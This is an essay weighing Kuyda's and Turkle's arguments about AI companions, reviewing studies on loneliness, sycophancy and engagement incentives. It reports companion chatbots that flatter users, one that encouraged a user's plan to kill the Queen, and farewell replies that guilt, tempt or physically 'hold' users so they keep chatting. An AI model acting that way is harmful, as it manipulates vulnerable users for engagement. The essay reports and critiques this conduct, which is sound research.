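To study longer periods, researchers have mostly had to observe people who already use companions. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners and other roles. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Those who were using the chatbots more intensively by then, or confiding in them more, spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The difference in time spent with people accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and well-being.

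This is what one would expect if companions replaced time with people. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use, so they can't tell which changed first. The same pattern would appear if users had moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then turned to a chatbot. Participants' use of the app in the first survey had no direct link to their well-being a year later, and the indirect link, through continued use, was very small. In a 12-month study that selfctrl describes, heavier social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation four months later. That order makes it harder to attribute the whole association to lonely people turning to chatbots, though something else could have caused both.

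The Character.AI survey also bears on Kuyda's claim that companions are a stepping stone. If they generally worked that way, we would expect many users to need them less over time. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 users had stopped. We don't know whether they had found friends or just got bored, but the heaviest users at the start were the most likely to still be using the app. Among those who stayed, the number who described a relationship of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Kuyda could fairly answer that her divorced user also kept his Replika. But continued use still doesn't fit the idea of a stepping stone well, and her claim would need evidence that people who keep their companions see more of other people, which this survey doesn't provide.

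In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked the services. People in the two-week group became less lonely than those in the one-day group and saw more people face to face, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. The effect on loneliness during the trial was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and general well-being didn't change. More people dropped out of the one-day group. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI for, so their expectations may have contributed to the results.

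Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When participants explained what had changed, some said they had asked family members for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues. People can become isolated this way just by no longer asking each other for small favours, without growing impatient with friction or falling for a machine, as Turkle describes. The trial is the best evidence so far that chatbots can displace human contact, but we can't use it to predict what would happen to someone who gave up a Replika. A person who lost their only confidant might be lonelier after two weeks, not less so.

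### Friction and the habits people carry over

The middle step in Turkle's argument, that ease makes people impatient with one another, had no good test until 2026. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to affirm the user's views and reasoning, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In a single-session experiment, 592 people described a personal problem, discussed it with one of the chatbots and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

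The researchers then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations about personal matters with a chatbot. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this smaller gap accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction. But they did not spend less time with others.

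This finding supports Turkle, although the effect is modest and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. It also reveals an ambiguity in her argument. She says that people come to expect less of one another, but these participants seem to have expected more, since they found ordinary conversation lacking compared with a chatbot that understood them at once. Perhaps people come to expect more ease from one another but less commitment. That would fit what Turkle told Hayes about judging other people by what a chatbot can deliver, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the part about ease.

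Kuyda could point out that the neutral chatbot was also an AI, so the comparison shows the effect of flattery, and a companion doesn't have to flatter. A therapist who follows Rogers can accept a client without endorsing the client's plan to stop speaking to a sister. The distinction is fair, but users may not welcome a companion that doesn't flatter them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to.

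The trial also counts against Kuyda's claim that users don't carry habits from the app into the rest of their lives. Users carried over an attitude in three weeks, not a way of behaving, so she could still defend the narrower claim that behaviour doesn't carry over. People who are rude to a Replika may be polite at work, and none of these studies shows otherwise. But Kuyda can't deny carry-over altogether, because her stepping-stone argument depends on it. If users bring self-acceptance from the app into their friendships, they might also bring an expectation that others will always be patient. She would need to explain why only the good effects carry over, and nothing in the trials explains this. Guingrich and Graziano's trial found neither good nor bad effects on users' social health.

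The last step in Turkle's argument, that less practice leads to less empathy, has the least evidence. Measuring loneliness doesn't test it, since a person could be less lonely and less considerate at the same time. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing it in a further experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot made them no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's side. But each participant had only one conversation, and Turkle is worried about the effects of years of them.

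## What companions are built to maximise and what each side would change

### Kuyda's warning and her metric

In a TED talk released in January 2025, which Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship* quotes at length, Kuyda called AI companions "potentially the most dangerous tech that humans ever created". She feared that a companion could understand its user better than any person does, and that people would then lose the will to deal with one another. In her view, the worst thing a developer could do was optimise for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product. She said that relationships that keep people addicted are almost always unhealthy, yet "high engagement numbers are what we praise AI companion companies for".

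Kuyda warned her audience that people had been so excited about what social media could do for them that they overlooked what it might do to them. In a 2024 interview, Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, she credited that distinction to Turkle, called her "a brilliant mind" and said the remark had stuck with her forever. She didn't discuss Turkle's criticism of companions in the interview.

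Kuyda wants companions to maximise a human flourishing metric instead of engagement. She said on Masters of Scale that flourishing includes meaning and purpose, deep social connections, mental and physical health, and financial stability. It differs from happiness, since someone in mourning may be unhappy and still be flourishing. She also does not want a companion to maximise contact with other people at any cost, and said it should sometimes tell its user to drop a friend who is pushing them down.

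That example shows how hard the metric would be to apply. The companion hears only one side of the friendship, and a company that cared only about engagement would also welcome the end of that friendship. To tell good advice from bad, Luka would have to find out how users were doing months or years later, including those who had deleted the app, and compare them with similar people who had never used it. It would also have to report the parts of the metric separately, because a single average could hide opposing changes like those described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026).

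Kuyda's list resembles the questionnaire used by Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which also covers character and virtue. She didn't mention that part, though it is the closest to Turkle's worry that people will become less able to care for one another.

Kuyda gave no results for the metric in the talk or the interview. The research she cites for Replika concerns loneliness and suicidal thoughts, which are only a small part of what she says should count. Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, also argues in KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* for judging AI by how well it improves people's lives.

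### What the training rewards

Kuyda imagines a companion that notices its user hasn't talked to a friend for a couple of months and suggests writing a note. A companion could go further and tell the user to close the app and call the friend. Developers can train a chatbot by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more like the high-scoring ones, so whether it learns to give this advice depends on the criteria they use to score them.

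If a company scores its companion on time spent in the app, advice to do something elsewhere lowers the score whenever a user follows it. The companion would learn to keep the conversation going, even if nobody at the company wanted to isolate anyone.

Scoring replies by user approval gives a less predictable result. Some users would be grateful for the push, but a user who opened the app to avoid a difficult friend would probably prefer sympathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that the sympathetic reply would usually score higher.

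Long-term wellbeing is the only one of these targets that reliably rewards the advice when it is good. But the friendship may take months to revive, and by then the user has exchanged thousands of messages with the companion, so developers can't easily tell which of them helped. They could compare two versions of the companion, one that encourages users to see friends and one that doesn't, and survey both groups a year later. But according to TBPN Digest's summary of an August 2025 interview, *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash, AI psychosis* (2025), Kuyda has said that companies can't run such comparisons on users who are already attached, because changing the model feels to them like replacing a partner. A company could avoid this problem by assigning new users to a version when they sign up and letting them keep it.

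Kuyda has described Luka doing something closer to scoring users' approval. She told Masters of Scale that the company trained its models heavily on a large collection of "conversations that make people feel better", and learned from users' feedback what was working. She said that Luka doesn't train on conversations from the app, so its trainers presumably wrote much of that collection. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she similarly described the purpose of a conversation as making the user feel a certain way afterwards. This is a kinder goal than maximising time in the app, but a companion can also make users feel better by flattering them.

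According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), Kuyda said Luka deliberately made its first models "love-bomb" users to compensate for how little the models understood. One user told his Replika that he was thinking of killing the Queen, and it went along with the idea. He travelled to Windsor Castle, where police caught him. Kuyda concluded that a companion that agrees with everything isn't safe, even if its makers mean well.

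### Who pays for companionship

Kuyda wants users to pay for their companions, because a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to hold users' attention. TBPN Digest reports that she would ban advertising in companions. Replika charges a subscription, and she told Masters of Scale that she hoped to eventually let users decide what to pay based on how much it had helped them.

A flat subscription removes one bad incentive, since a user who chats for five hours a day pays no more than one who chats for five minutes. But the company still needs users to renew, so it loses revenue when someone makes friends and cancels after three months, even though the flourishing metric would count that as a success. Replika also reserves erotic content for paying users. When Rödder suggested that this might tie them more closely to the app, Kuyda answered, "If it helps you feel better – why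 not?", although her own account of flourishing requires more than feeling better.

Turkle objects that the technology industry sells a remedy for an isolation it helped create while governments cut public support. Her objection applies to the whole market, not just its pricing. Muldoon and Parke (2025) make a similar criticism in *Cruel companionship*. They argue that companions turn intimacy into a commodity, and that a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, which they call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". Their title adapts the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but gets in its way. They say that as public services withdraw, the apps encourage people to treat loneliness as a private problem they must pay to manage. They also object that Luka aimed advertisements at lonely men and people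 with childhood trauma.

Muldoon and Parke's argument is theoretical. A company could profit from prolonged loneliness without having prolonged anyone's. But if a companion did have this effect, a user who feels better every evening may not notice that they are seeing fewer people. Muldoon and Parke also point out that the incentive could become stronger. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold.

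In the TED talk Kuyda, like Turkle, blamed mobile phones and social media for the loneliness crisis. But she said people were "way past that point" of being able to disconnect, so only more powerful technology could bring them back together. The argument is risky because the makers of the next harmful product could also use it.

Kuyda's best reply is about people who are lonely now. She told the TED audience about a man whose wife of 40 years had died, and said his Replika gave him the confidence to meet people and even start dating. Luka didn't cut anyone's mental health budget, and closing the app wouldn't have found him a counsellor. Turkle could answer that cheap companions make it easier for governments to keep cutting these budgets. That is plausible, but to show it she would need evidence of why governments cut particular services.

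### When Luka changed its users' companions

In early 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users reacted as if they had lost someone. The company had a reason to act, because users had complained about unprompted sexual messages from their companions. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of unsolicited sexual content, including cases where the companion ignored commands to stop. But other users had built romantic relationships around the feature. Some were so distraught that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit felt they had to post suicide prevention information.

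Users were already strongly attached to their companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. In a small, mostly male survey described in PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children*, users often blamed the developers for the change and saw their companion as a fellow victim. One recalled trying to support their Replika through it, as it had supported them. Turkle had seen Tamagotchi owners grow more attached in the same way, by caring for their toys.

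Kuyda told Masters of Scale that some of the safety updates had been "maybe a little bit too robust", and that she had phoned hundreds of users to hear what was wrong. She compared the experience to waking up with a husband who was suddenly five times smarter, and wanting the old one back. Luka then let users return to earlier versions. In August 2025 it was still running a small model from 2020 for people who refused to switch, according to TBPN Digest.

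A study published in November 2026 supports the idea that a company's power over a companion troubles its users, though it isn't a direct test of the 2023 change. Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026), in *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, analysed 1,131 online posts and surveyed 610 people. Кулецкая (2026), in *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on Demand"), reported for the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the posts were Reddit discussions of Replika and that the survey covered Americans who used its companions. A companion's warmth and availability were associated with less vulnerability and higher wellbeing. Control by the company was associated with a greater sense of unequal power, more vulnerability and lower wellbeing. The companion's emotional abilities had the same associations as company control, perhaps because users have more to lose when it seems to understand them.

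A survey like this can't establish cause, and unhappy users may be quicker to resent the company. The events of 2023 still expose a weakness in Kuyda's theory of acceptance. She thinks a companion should never leave its user, but the company that owns it can change it or switch it off, so the acceptance it offers depends on company policy. Letting users keep old versions reduces the risk, though the company also decides how long to maintain them.

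### When users try to say goodbye

A companion designed to send its user back to other people would at least have to let the user leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested whether companions on six popular apps do this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had a language model play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges, and they collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app.

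They classed 31% of Replika's replies as emotionally manipulative. The rates were higher for PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) and lower for Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%), with an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted that the companion would suffer, tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, or described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

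The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people who had just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Every tactic kept people longer, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained the effect of the withheld remark, and anger made people write more in reply to all the tactics. Many stayed to be polite. When a chatbot said it feared being left alone, one participant told it, "You have been more than enough."

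The audit doesn't show that anyone at Luka designed these replies. A model can pick up lines like "You're leaving already?" from the human writing it learned from, since friends say them too. The conversations were short and came from new accounts, so longstanding users may get different replies. When Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Masters of Scale, mentioned a dinner to her Replika, it told her to go and get ready, saying it didn't want her to be late.

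Even so, nearly a third is a lot for a company whose founder had warned against engagement. The researchers used replies from the audit in their May 2025 experiment, so the audit describes Replika around the time Kuyda stepped down, before the 2026 rebuild. Whether or not Luka intended the replies, it could have found them with the same simple test and trained the model not to produce them. Flourish's result suggests this is feasible. Removing them may even be good for business, since in a further experiment the manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

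### Better goals or fewer artificial persons

Kuyda's remedies mostly rely on companies. She wants them to adopt the flourishing metric and to tell people, when they download a companion, what its main goal is and how it makes money. She prefers industry standards to laws partly because she thinks the technology changes too fast for officials to understand. In October 2025 she asked Rödder what regulation could really do, and answered herself, "It can ban things." Yet two months earlier she had proposed a ban herself, on advertising in companions. A company that gave up advertising voluntarily would have to compete with others that hadn't.

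Turkle wants chatbots to stop posing as persons, and she wants society to spend money on human services instead. The first proposal would remove most of what Replika sells, which is a named companion with a face and a history with its user. Users who never became attached would be spared distress like that of 2023, but they would also miss whatever comfort the attachment gives. Better services would help people whether or not Turkle is right about chatbots. Therapy alone wouldn't give them the friend Kuyda thinks they lack, so some of the money would have to go to places where people meet.

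Kuyda and Turkle come closest to agreeing when they discuss children. Kuyda said in her TED talk that companies shouldn't offer children companions until they know they are "doing a great job with adults", and that young people have plenty of chances to make friends at school. Turkle fears that children who grow up with AI companions won't learn to deal with people.

Luka has been less careful than Kuyda's principle requires. Italy's data protection authority fined it €5 million in 2025. Kuyda told Rödder that the case was mainly about "simple things", such as whether Replika had an age gate, and that it now had one. The authority treated the case more seriously, finding that Luka had no way of checking ages in early 2023, although the company said it excluded minors, and that the check it added later was still deficient. It also found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing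 users' data.

Rödder reported that she had to state her age to sign up, but not prove it. Kuyda rejected identity checks because Luka would then have to store government documents alongside very sensitive conversations, which is a reasonable concern. She added that most users are over 30. But if Luka relies on the ages people enter, that figure can't show how many children lied about their age.

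Recent laws reflect concerns on both sides. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to remind known minors of this at least every three hours. That addresses Turkle's concern about honesty, but the chatbot can still say "I". China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 is closer to Kuyda's concern with goals, though she would dislike the method. It barred companies from designing services to replace social interaction or induce dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave.
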